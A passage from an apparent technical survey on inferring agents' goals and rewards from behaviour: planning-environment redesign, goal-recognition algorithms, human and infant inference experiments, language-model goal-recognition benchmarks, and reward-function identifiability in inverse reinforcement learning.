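A designer can use the same search for purposes other than early recognition. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) presents GER, a framework that accepts any measure computed from the agent's possible plans. One such measure, for privacy, counts the fewest steps an optimal agent can take before revealing its goal, whereas the wcd counts the most. The original airport room scores 0 on privacy despite its wcd of 4, because a passenger may turn immediately. Four barriers raise the score to 4 by leaving the middle column as the only way into the far row, so that every shortest route to either gate begins with the same four steps. Other measures can be used to keep the agent close to chosen places, such as airport shops, or away from dangerous ones.

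GER first computes a library of optimal plans for all the goals and then tries removing actions. It can get the wcd directly from the beginnings of the stored plans, whereas latest-split has to solve new planning problems after every removal. On the IPC-Grid problems that both methods could improve, Pozanco and colleagues found that GER took 1.1 seconds on average and latest-split took 119.9. But across all 300 environments, GER improved only about 16% of problems on the transparency and privacy measures within 15 minutes. When there are many optimal plans, building the library can take up the whole time limit. The researchers also capped the library at 1,000 plans, and GER is guaranteed to find the best redesign for these measures only if the library is complete.

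### Recognising a goal while the agent acts

Environment design takes place before any agent acts, and it limits how long the goal of any agent that might enter can stay hidden. Online recognition starts from the actions of one agent and cannot change the environment. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* cites work by Gall, Ruml and Keren that combines the two, with the observer changing the environment while the agent is still acting.

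In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner gave online recognition its usual form, in which the observer has a model of the environment, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses it. Ramírez and Geffner's first method keeps every goal for which some optimal plan fits the observations. This is the same test that the wcd uses, so at most one goal remains once the observer has seen an optimal agent take more steps than the wcd.

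Their second method, from 2010, allows for agents that stray from the best route. For each goal, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order and the cheapest plan that does not. If the second costs Δ more than the first, the observations have a likelihood of

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

under that goal. This is the formula behind the kiosk's 64% after the step north, where the likelihoods with β = 1 are 0.88 for the kiosk and 0.5 for the bench.

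The prefix theorem does not hold for this method. If a walker at the fork steps left, the library becomes the better explanation, but stepping back restores the tie, so a path that favours one goal can be extended into one that favours neither. Keren and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that their algorithms therefore may not find the wcd for an observer who uses this method. Ramírez and Geffner's method also has to solve two planning problems for every candidate goal. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) proves that recognition based on cost differences is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning in the worst case.

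*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) avoids planning at recognition time. It learns one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations by agents pursuing that goal. When it sees the beginning of a new trajectory, it compares each observed action with the action each policy predicts, averages the squared differences, and chooses the goal with the smallest average. The researchers tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated action in each state. GAIL and AIRL train a policy to produce behaviour that a second model cannot distinguish from the demonstrations, and AIRL also learns a reward function.

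One experiment shows that an agent's habits can reveal its goal when shortest routes leave it ambiguous. Agents started at the left side of a grid and headed for either the upper right or lower right corner. Those heading for the upper corner always went up first and then right, while those heading for the lower corner went right first and then down. A first move to the right is non-distinctive because it begins a shortest route to either corner, but in the demonstrations, agents heading for the upper corner never started that way. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from only the first 20% to 40% of each path. A rival system called GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how valuable each action is for each goal, performed at about chance. The demonstrations had narrowed down the routes the observer needed to consider, much as a barrier would.

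The advantage is smaller when agents have no such habits. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine how many goals a system finds with how often its answers are right. A perfect score is 1. The wasteful agents made pointless turns before each action.

| Behaviour | Candidate goals | Part of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
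| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Wasteful | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAQL still does best when there are few goals and only the first tenth of the path is visible. Each score is an average over ten recognition tasks, and GRAQL's results in the two-goal rows have standard deviations above 0.3, so the smaller gaps between systems are weak evidence that one is better. With six goals and a tenth of the path visible, no system scores as high as 0.6, even for optimal agents. GRAIL also needs demonstrations for every candidate goal from agents with the same habits as the observed agent, and it cannot recognise a goal outside that set.

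## What do people conclude before and after paths diverge?

Psychologists have measured what people conclude from unfinished paths, and in simple displays these judgements come close to what the methods described so far calculate an observer should conclude. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people imagine how an agent would act under each possible goal, and use something like Bayes' rule to work back from the actions to the goal. They tested this in two experiments. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, analysed both in more detail and added a third. They model the agent as Boltzmann-rational, with costs proportional to the distance moved.

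### Three letters and a wall

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 squares high. The dot left a trail, so nobody had to remember its route. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A was always in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, while C appeared in one of four places. A wall rising from the bottom edge stood in the alien's way. The wall was solid in some displays and had a gap the alien could pass through in others.

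Each animation stopped before the alien reached a goal, for example at points 3, 7, 10, 11 or 13 along its path. Participants chose the most likely goal, then compared the other two with it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" through "half as likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers turned these ratings into probabilities that added up to 1 and averaged them over the participants. Participants saw the shortest paths first in the set of 99 different displays, so that nobody had already seen how a path continued.

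Two displays with a solid wall reproduce the situation in the corridor. The alien takes the same route over the top of the wall in both, and up to point 10 this is essentially the shortest way to either A or B. People gave A and B similar probabilities throughout this stretch. The alien then heads for A in one display and for B in the other, and people's ratings quickly shifted toward the goal it was approaching.

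People interpreted the same route differently when the wall had a gap. An alien heading for B would have taken the shorter path through the gap, so going over the top was evidence against B.

| Wall | Route | Ratings before the turn | Alien turns towards | Ratings after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Over the top | A and B about equal | A or B | Favour the goal it turned towards |
| With a gap | Over the top | A nearly twice as likely as B | B | Favour B |
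| With a gap | Through the gap | B most likely, A about half as likely | A | Favour A |

People were therefore taking into account routes the alien had not used, which the Boltzmann formula includes in its denominator. An average near one half does not establish that participants saw a tie, since two confident groups that disagreed could produce the same average as 16 undecided people. Participants could, however, report a tie directly, because the first option on the scale was "equally likely".

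### Four explanations of the ratings

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models:

- A fixed-goal model, in which the alien has one goal throughout and any detour is a mistake.
- A changing-goal model, in which the alien may drop its goal after any step and pick a new one.
- A subgoal model, in which the alien may want to pass through some other square on the way to its final goal.
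- A cue rule, in which the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards.

The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements in all three experiments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
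| Cue rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the cue rule did almost as well as the changing-goal model because most displays showed an alien going straight to its goal, and every sensible rule gives the same answer for those. The two models' predictions differ when the alien has gone over the top of a wall that has a gap. At point 10, its latest step suits A and B equally well, so the cue rule rates them about equal, but people still favoured A because of what the alien had done earlier.

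The fixed-goal model has the opposite fault of discounting old evidence too slowly. Suppose the early path has made A 20 times as likely as B, and the alien then takes a step that is 7.4 times as probable if it wants B as if it wants A. With a fixed goal, the odds are still 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. Now suppose the alien has a 25% chance of choosing afresh between the two goals before each step. The probability of A falls from 95% to 84% before the new step, and the step then raises the probability of B to 59%. The odds before any step can never exceed 7 to 1, however long the earlier record, so one or two clear steps are enough to reverse them. The cue rule corresponds to a fresh choice before every step, so it starts from even odds each time and would put B at 88%.

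A 25% chance of a fresh choice also best fitted the ratings in the first experiment. It makes no difference before the paths diverge, since an alien that switches between A and B still takes the same steps.

### Judging in retrospect

In the second experiment, a new group of 16 people saw each path up to its last stopping point. The researchers then marked an earlier point and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" there. Someone who believes the goal never changes must give the same answer for every point on the path, because the ending shows what the alien wanted all along. In the corridor, such an observer would see the walker turn left and conclude that the walker was already heading for the library during the first four steps.

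Even after seeing the ending, people's ratings for early points remained uncertain and approached the final goal only for points near the end. Baker and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between these ratings and those the first group gave without seeing the ending. The fixed-goal and subgoal models both fitted badly, since neither lets the goal change along the path.

A short calculation shows how later steps can inform the reading of earlier ones without settling it. Let r be the chance that the agent chooses afresh between two goals before each step, and let p be the probability that it was pursuing the library when it turned. If the steps before the turn suited both goals equally, the probability that it was already pursuing the library n steps earlier is

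½ + (p − ½)(1 − r)ⁿ.

With p at 90% and r at 25%, the result is 80% one step before the turn and 63% four steps before it. The best-fitting r in the retrospective experiment was 65%, which gives 64% one step before the turn and 51% four steps before it. With r at zero, the result is 90% at every point.

The higher value of r may partly reflect how the question was worded. Asking what the alien had in mind at one moment suggests that its goal may have been different at another. The instructions also said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to infer changes of goal.

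The third experiment gave people a reason to think the goal was constant. Twenty-three participants saw up to four complete paths by the same alien, each from a different starting point to the same visible goal. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would take a direct route or one through a particular square. If every earlier path had made a detour through that square, people expected another detour. More examples and larger detours strengthened this expectation. When a wall explained the bend in the path, people did not infer a subgoal. Only the subgoal model fitted these judgments well. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, while the changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of goal and does not predict another at the same place.

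No single model performed best in all three comparisons, so the experiments support inverse planning in general more firmly than any one account of the goals people have in mind. The setting also favoured such models because the instructions described the agent as intelligent, the first two experiments displayed every possible goal, and the agent seldom strayed far from an efficient route.

### What effort shows

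A different kind of tie arises when an agent reaches two outcomes equally often. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched an animated circle respond to a square and a triangle. When the square called, the circle jumped over a low barrier to reach it but turned back from a medium one. When the triangle called, the circle jumped over the medium barrier and turned back only from a high one. It therefore reached, and gave up on, each shape equally often.

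Those counts cannot show which shape the circle prefers, because swapping the square and the triangle leaves them unchanged. The barriers break this symmetry. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent maximises

utility = reward − cost.

Suppose the penalties for jumping the three barriers are 1, 2 and 3, and turning back is worth nothing. An agent that makes no mistakes jumps only if the reward is at least as large as the penalty. The square must then be worth between 1 and 2, and the triangle between 2 and 3. Without the refusals, the two jumps would show only that the square is worth at least 1 and the triangle at least 2, so the square could still be worth more.

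An agent that makes mistakes provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Suppose one hypothesis is that the circle values the triangle at 2.5 and the square at 1.5, and the other hypothesis swaps these values. If the circle is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, one set of the four events favours the first hypothesis by a factor of about 1.6, and a second set raises the factor to 2.5.

After the infants saw these events, both shapes appeared at the same distance on flat ground, and the circle went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The researchers ran the experiment with barriers, then ramps of different steepness, then gaps of different widths.

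| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the agent chose the shape it had worked less for | Looking time when it chose the shape it had worked harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Changing the obstacle mattered because a higher jump also covers a longer path at greater speed. The ramps controlled for distance and speed, and the gaps removed the difference in height. Looking times still differed in the same direction, so the infants were probably responding to something like effort. The researchers had predicted this direction for the ramp and gap experiments, but had made no directional prediction for the barrier experiment. These results are group averages, and they show only that infants ranked the two shapes, not how large they thought the difference in value was.

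### Following a goal as actions arrive

Later models are meant to reproduce human judgements in larger environments, where nobody could work out the best policy for every goal in advance. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can't do this either, so it looks ahead for a limited time, follows the partial plan it finds, and then looks ahead again. Their program, SIPS, keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the agent acts, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It extends a plan only when the agent has finished or departed from it.

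In tests of SIPS, an agent collected keys and opened doors in mazes to reach one of three gems. After a quarter of the path, SIPS typically gave the true gem a probability of 0.37, barely above its initial 0.33. This rose to 0.51 halfway along and 0.61 after three quarters. In one maze, all three gems remained possible after the agent picked up its first key, and SIPS ruled out the red gem only when the agent walked past the door to it. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, SIPS's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with human ones, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent. Six of the ten paths contained mistakes or failures, so this difference is better evidence of how people interpret errors than of how they judge paths that fit several goals equally well.

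All these studies told people the possible goals, but *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) did not. It showed 100 people an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks. Participants typed in as many guesses as they liked and could delete them later.

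An exact Bayesian observer is very uncertain after the first few blocks because many words remain possible. People were much less uncertain, and mostly guessed words that completed the letters already stacked. They then dropped guesses that would make the next action pointless. For example, someone who sees "i" placed on "nk" may guess "pink", but should drop that guess if the agent then puts a "t" on the "p". When the first letters were misleading, people kept their early guesses longer than an exact observer would.

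The researchers' new model similarly proposes a few words that complete the visible letters, then uses inverse planning to discard those that do not fit the actions. The researchers measured how much its guesses overlapped with the distribution of human guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.35 when it kept only two guesses at a time, and exact inference over every word scored 0.31. The overlap between two halves of the human participants was 0.44, so the model still does not fully reproduce how people guess.

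This suggests that people gave A and B similar ratings partly because the letters were visible. Without a list, people may feel confident because they have not thought of the alternatives. But the payment scheme may exaggerate the effect. A participant whose guesses included the right word received ten cents divided by the number of guesses, so adding a less likely word always lowered the expected bonus.

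Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, drop the assumption that the agent pursues a goal efficiently. They note that people often see others as following a routine, such as waiting for the green light before crossing. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the observed actions, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. In one example, a household robot picks up a toy, which fits both a routine for tidying the bedroom and one for putting toys on chairs in the living room. ROTE favours neither routine until the robot puts the toy on a chair. In a grid world where players move coloured blocks, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. *MindZero* (2026) adapts the same grid world to test whether a model can infer, from part of a person's path, which two blocks the person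 intends to put together.

### Language and vision models

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared people with models that take both text and images, again using mazes with keys and gems. Two of the tests used the same animation with different rules. The agent walks up and then turns right towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think gem B is the most likely goal, because an agent that wanted any other gem would have taken a closer key on the left. If keys can be reused, the blue key also opens the way to gem A, and people rate A and B almost equally likely.

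OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did the reverse, rating A and B about equal when keys worked once and favouring B when they could be reused. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also chose B under the reusable-key rule, where people saw a tie. Across all the reusable-key mazes, o3's ratings correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 between two halves of the human group. Under the other rules, o3 matched or came close to the human figure. The researchers' own system, LIRAS, scored 0.75 with reusable keys. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash only to translate the rules and pictures into a formal model, and a Bayesian program does the inference. When Gemini did the inference itself from the same formal model, the correlation fell to 0.45, so reading the pictures was not the only difficulty. The human data may understate uncertainty, because the researchers excluded 13 participants who had rated every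 gem as highly likely.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four language models written planning problems with an average of about 14 candidate goals. The models scored each goal and returned those tied for the highest score. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The comparison method counts how many of a goal's required actions have already occurred.

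| Recogniser | Goals returned, 10% of actions seen | Correct, 10% seen | Correct, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting required actions | 1.3 | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 44.3% | 44.8% |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer. When several goals fit the evidence equally well, a long list of goals is the right answer, although Gusmão and colleagues treat long lists as a weakness. The models sometimes chose one goal when others fitted just as well, which is a more serious fault. GPT-4o in particular tended to break ties by favouring the first goal among the options. The models had to give their scores before explaining them, and GPT-OSS generated several times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so the amount of reasoning may explain some of the difference between those two. The study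 had no human participants. The observed actions came from anywhere in the plan, and a single late action can separate goals that the first action alone would leave tied.

Performance also depends on what kind of intention a model has to recognise. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed animations of moving triangles to nine frontier models. The models came close to typical adults on clips of simple goal-directed movement, but attributed less intention than adults did on clips in which one triangle seems to respond to what the other is thinking. Models also do better when they can choose from a list of possible goals. In a benchmark described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), models infer what the wearer of a camera is trying to do. The best model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93%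 for people, but when models had to propose a goal themselves, they produced a relevant one 55% of the time.

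## What does even a complete policy leave undecided?

Suppose that an observer, unlike those so far, can watch all of an agent's behaviour in one environment for as long as they like, and so learns the exact probability of every action in every state. Seeing which way the walker turns at the fork breaks the tie there. But many different reward functions still produce exactly the same policy, and more data from the same environment cannot separate them.

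Two states are enough to show this. An employee spends the day in an office and a kitchen, and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

### If the agent makes no mistakes

Suppose the employee is optimal and always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Several rewards fit this behavior. The obvious explanation is that the kitchen is worth more than the office. A constant reward also fits, because if every step gives the same reward in either room, all policies are equally good. So does a reward of 1 whenever the employee does what the observer saw them do, and 0 otherwise. An observer could construct such a reward for any policy that uses one action per state.

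For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition for fitting an optimal policy, which comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that always follows the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action in each state to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. For the employee, this means only that the kitchen's reward is no lower than the office's. A difference of 0.01 or 1,000 satisfies the condition, and so does a constant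 reward, which makes both sides equal.

Amin and Singh regard some of this ambiguity as superficial. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states differ only in their units and zero point, so an optimal agent behaves identically under both in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and include the constant reward in it. No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with no preferences may do anything. The remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental, arises when two rewards are consistent with the behaviour in this environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

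*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, points out that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long the task lasts. In the corridor, each step gives a reward of −1 until the walker arrives. Adding 2 to every step makes that reward +1, so the walker would do best never to arrive.

### If the agent makes mistakes

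Mistakes carry information, because an agent with a strong preference makes fewer of them. Cao and colleagues work with the entropy-regularised agent, whose bonus for unpredictable choices depends on the entropy −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and 0.69 when it chooses evenly between two. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards plus 1/β times this entropy. Its policy is

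π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where Q(s, a) and V(s) include future bonuses.

Suppose the employee now chooses the kitchen 86% of the time from either room, and the observer knows that β is 1. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would make the employee choose evenly. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) stress this point in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because researchers often cite the constant reward as proof that the inverse problem is hopeless. For agents of this kind, other rewards still fit the same choices, so the policy doesn't identify a unique reward.

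Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting the definition of Q gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′)V(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The observer knows everything on the right except the values V. The first theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the policy places no restriction on them. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, put these numbers into the formula in place of V, and obtain a reward that produces the observed policy. It is the only reward that produces this policy and gives each state the chosen value.

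The proof has to show that an agent with the resulting reward would value the states at v. Let g(s) be the agent's true value for state s minus the chosen value v(s). Cao and colleagues show that g(s) always lies between γ times its smallest value and γ times its largest. Since γ is below 1, the largest value cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative, so g(s) is zero for every state.

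Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies k probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent. The observer therefore has n(k − 1) numbers, and

nk − n(k − 1) = n

unknowns remain free, one for each state. On a floor with 100 squares and five actions, the observer knows 400 numbers and needs 500. One of the free numbers only adds a constant to every reward, which leaves 99 that change the reward in more interesting ways.

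### Three rewards, one policy

The two rooms have four unknown rewards, and the policy supplies two numbers. The next table gives three of the rewards that fit.

| Room | Action | Probability | Presence reward | Arrival reward | Exit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | stay | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | move to the kitchen | 86% | 0 | 1.8 | −9 |
| Kitchen | stay | 86% | 2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Kitchen | move to the office | 14% | 2 | 0 | 12 |

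The presence reward gives the employee 2 for every step that begins in the kitchen. The arrival reward gives 1.8 for every step that ends there. The exit reward gives 12 for leaving the kitchen, as if the employee disliked it, but subtracts 9 for returning, which the employee must do before leaving again, so it is still better to stay most of the time. A round trip from the office to the kitchen and back is worth 1.8 under all three rewards. For the exit reward, this is −9 + 0.9 × 12.

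These rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the office has a potential of 0, shaping turns the presence reward into the arrival reward when the kitchen's potential is 2, and into the exit reward when it is −10. The potential added on entering a state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it, because the formula already includes the discount for one step. Over an endless trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

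Shaping was already known to preserve optimal policies. Cao and colleagues add a converse for entropy-regularised agents. Replacing the chosen values v with other values v′ is the same as shaping with the potential v − v′, so any two rewards that fit the policy differ only by shaping. Because R depends only on the state and the action, the shaping term here is an average over the states the action may lead to. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational agents leave the same ambiguity. In the two rooms, a Boltzmann-rational employee with β = 1 also chooses the kitchen 86% of the time under each of the three rewards.

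The tie at the fork ended as soon as the walker turned. But the presence and exit rewards predict the same probabilities in both rooms at every step, so each step has a likelihood ratio of 1. An observer who starts with even odds still has even odds after a year of watching.

The policy also leaves open whether the employee is planning ahead. Under the presence reward, both actions in a room give the same immediate reward, so the preference for the kitchen comes entirely from what follows. Under the arrival reward, the two rooms have the same value, so the preference comes entirely from the immediate reward. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be explained by immediate rewards alone. To construct this explanation, the observer sets v to zero, so that each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability, divided by β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call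 this the myopic reward in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the two rooms, it equals the arrival reward minus 1.95.

An observer can make the answer unique by adding an assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes conventions of this kind from econometrics and machine learning, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses one to pick a single reward from those that fit. Suppose the observer assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both rooms. Then the only reward that fits gives 18 for entering the kitchen and −18 for leaving it. This reward is a convenient representative of the group, but the policy doesn't support it any better than the other three.

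### When one environment is enough

Some assumptions are more than conventions because the observer may have independent reasons to believe them. One example is that the task ends after a known number of steps and the reward stays the same throughout. The agent's policy then changes as the end approaches, which helps the observer separate immediate rewards from future ones.

The last decision is especially informative because nothing follows it. At that step, an employee in the kitchen with the presence reward leaves half the time, because both actions give a reward of 2. With the arrival reward the employee leaves 14% of the time, and with the exit reward 99.99%. If the reward could change from step to step, the ambiguity would return, because the observer could assign each remaining step its own reward.

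Kim and colleagues worked out when observing behaviour over a fixed number of steps is enough to identify the reward in deterministic environments. Their agents are entropy-regularised and start in a known state. A trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward (with β = 1), so an observer can calculate the difference between two trajectories' total rewards from their probabilities. They call this weak identifiability. They call a reward strongly identifiable if the observer can also recover the reward of each action in each state, up to one constant added to all of them.

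Recovering single rewards from totals requires solving a system of linear equations. Each trajectory contributes one equation, whose coefficients are the number of times the agent took each action in each state. Enough trajectories must differ in these counts. Kim and colleagues consider environments in which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. They prove that, if the task is long enough, the equations have a solution of the required kind exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

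A building where the employee must change rooms at every step fails this test, even if there are two doors to choose between, because every loop has an even length. Adding 9 to every reward in the office and subtracting 10 from every reward in the kitchen leaves the policy unchanged, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and every trajectory from the same start alternates between the rooms in the same way. An environment passes if it has at least one place where the agent can stand still, because that creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is.

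The task also has to last long enough. If every combination of state and action is possible after exactly T₀ steps, a task of 2T₀ steps is sufficient. In the original two rooms, T₀ is 2, so four steps are enough. But the observer needs many recordings of the complete task, because each one shows only one choice at each step.

Random transitions can make the reward impossible to recover. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability. A reward that gives 10 extra in one state then produces the same policy as a constant reward, choosing all actions equally often, because the agent cannot do anything to reach that state more often. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to some environments with random transitions. Besides the condition on loops, they require each state to have as many actions with independent effects as it has possible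 next states.

A task without a fixed end may also be enough to identify the reward if it depends only on the state. Such a reward has n unknowns instead of nk. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. If the environment is deterministic, or has enough independent actions, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. The office and the kitchen are linked because the employee can reach either from the office. The 86% preference then fixes the difference between their rewards at 2, which leaves only the presence reward as a candidate.

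The policy gives a partial test of this assumption. Under a state-only reward, the employee would favour the kitchen equally strongly from both rooms. If the employee moved to the kitchen 86% of the time but stayed there only half the time, no state-only reward would fit. But passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, since an employee with the exit reward would pass too.

### What other data leave open

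Skalse and colleagues worked out what would remain undecided about the reward given unlimited data of several kinds, including people's comparisons of trajectories. They let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to, which adds another ambiguity when actions have chance outcomes. Suppose a lift stops at the second or third floor with equal probability. A reward of 4 for the second floor and 0 for the third has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for each, so both give the same policy. They call this change *S′-redistribution*. The term also covers any change to the rewards of impossible steps, because those rewards don't affect the expected value.

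| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, using all equally good actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories from either of these two agents | The same changes, plus any change at steps the agent cannot reach |
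| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change at unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Changes at impossible steps only |

In the noisy comparisons, a person chooses the better trajectory with a probability that follows the Boltzmann formula. How much can be learned from these comparisons depends heavily on the length of the trajectories. If every trajectory starts in the office and never ends, the presence and exit rewards give each one the same total, so comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards. Comparing single steps can distinguish them, because someone with the presence reward is indifferent between leaving the kitchen and staying there for one step, while someone with the exit reward nearly always prefers leaving.

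Removing the noise from comparisons can make them less informative, because the observer then learns only which trajectory is better, not by how much. In some environments, reward functions that fit every error-free comparison of trajectory pieces can still have different best policies. Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most of the popular kinds leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment.

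### Places the agent never goes

Recorded trajectories contain less information than the full policy because they leave out the states the agent never visits. If the employee's pass doesn't open the basement, the reward for being in the basement could be anything.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give the general form of this result for entropy-regularised agents in tasks of fixed length, where the reward may differ from step to step. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes to steps of probability zero. Skalse and colleagues had already proved a similar result for finitely many states and actions, but the 2026 theorem also covers continuous ones, such as the steering angle of a car. A driver chooses any single exact angle with probability zero, so the reward for that angle can change without affecting the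 distribution of trajectories.

Entropy-regularised agents try every available action, so all such agents in the same environment with the same starting states leave the same steps unvisited, whatever their rewards. A perfectly optimal agent leaves much more undecided, because it also avoids places it could reach. If the walker always goes to the canteen, the observer learns only that the library isn't attractive enough to draw the walker away.

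More recordings help only with the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as distance and noise. When error in the estimated weights is measured by its effect on behaviour, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of recordings, so doubling them roughly halves it. Some combinations of weights may change the reward only by shaping or at unvisited steps, and more recordings cannot identify those combinations.

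### When the ambiguity matters

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the policy gives the same answer to the observer's question, for example when the observer only wants to predict the employee's movements in the same two rooms. But the policy isn't enough to tell whether the employee enjoys being in the kitchen or enjoys leaving it, even if nothing in the building changes.

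Now suppose someone locks the kitchen door while the employee is inside. Trying to leave now has the same result as staying. If the observer applies the rewards in the table to the same actions as before, they predict very different behaviour:

| Reward | Predicted probability of trying the locked door at each step |
|---|---|
| Presence | 50% |
| Arrival | 14% |
| Exit | 99.99% |

With the exit reward, the observer predicts that the employee will keep trying the door forever, because each attempt gives 12 and the employee no longer loses reward by returning. Potential shaping is harmless in a new environment only if the potentials are calculated from the states that the agent actually reaches. If the observer had shaped the presence reward in this way, a failed attempt to leave would have the same reward as staying, and all three predictions would be 50%. But the original data contain no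 failed attempts, so the observer cannot learn from them what reward a failed attempt should have.

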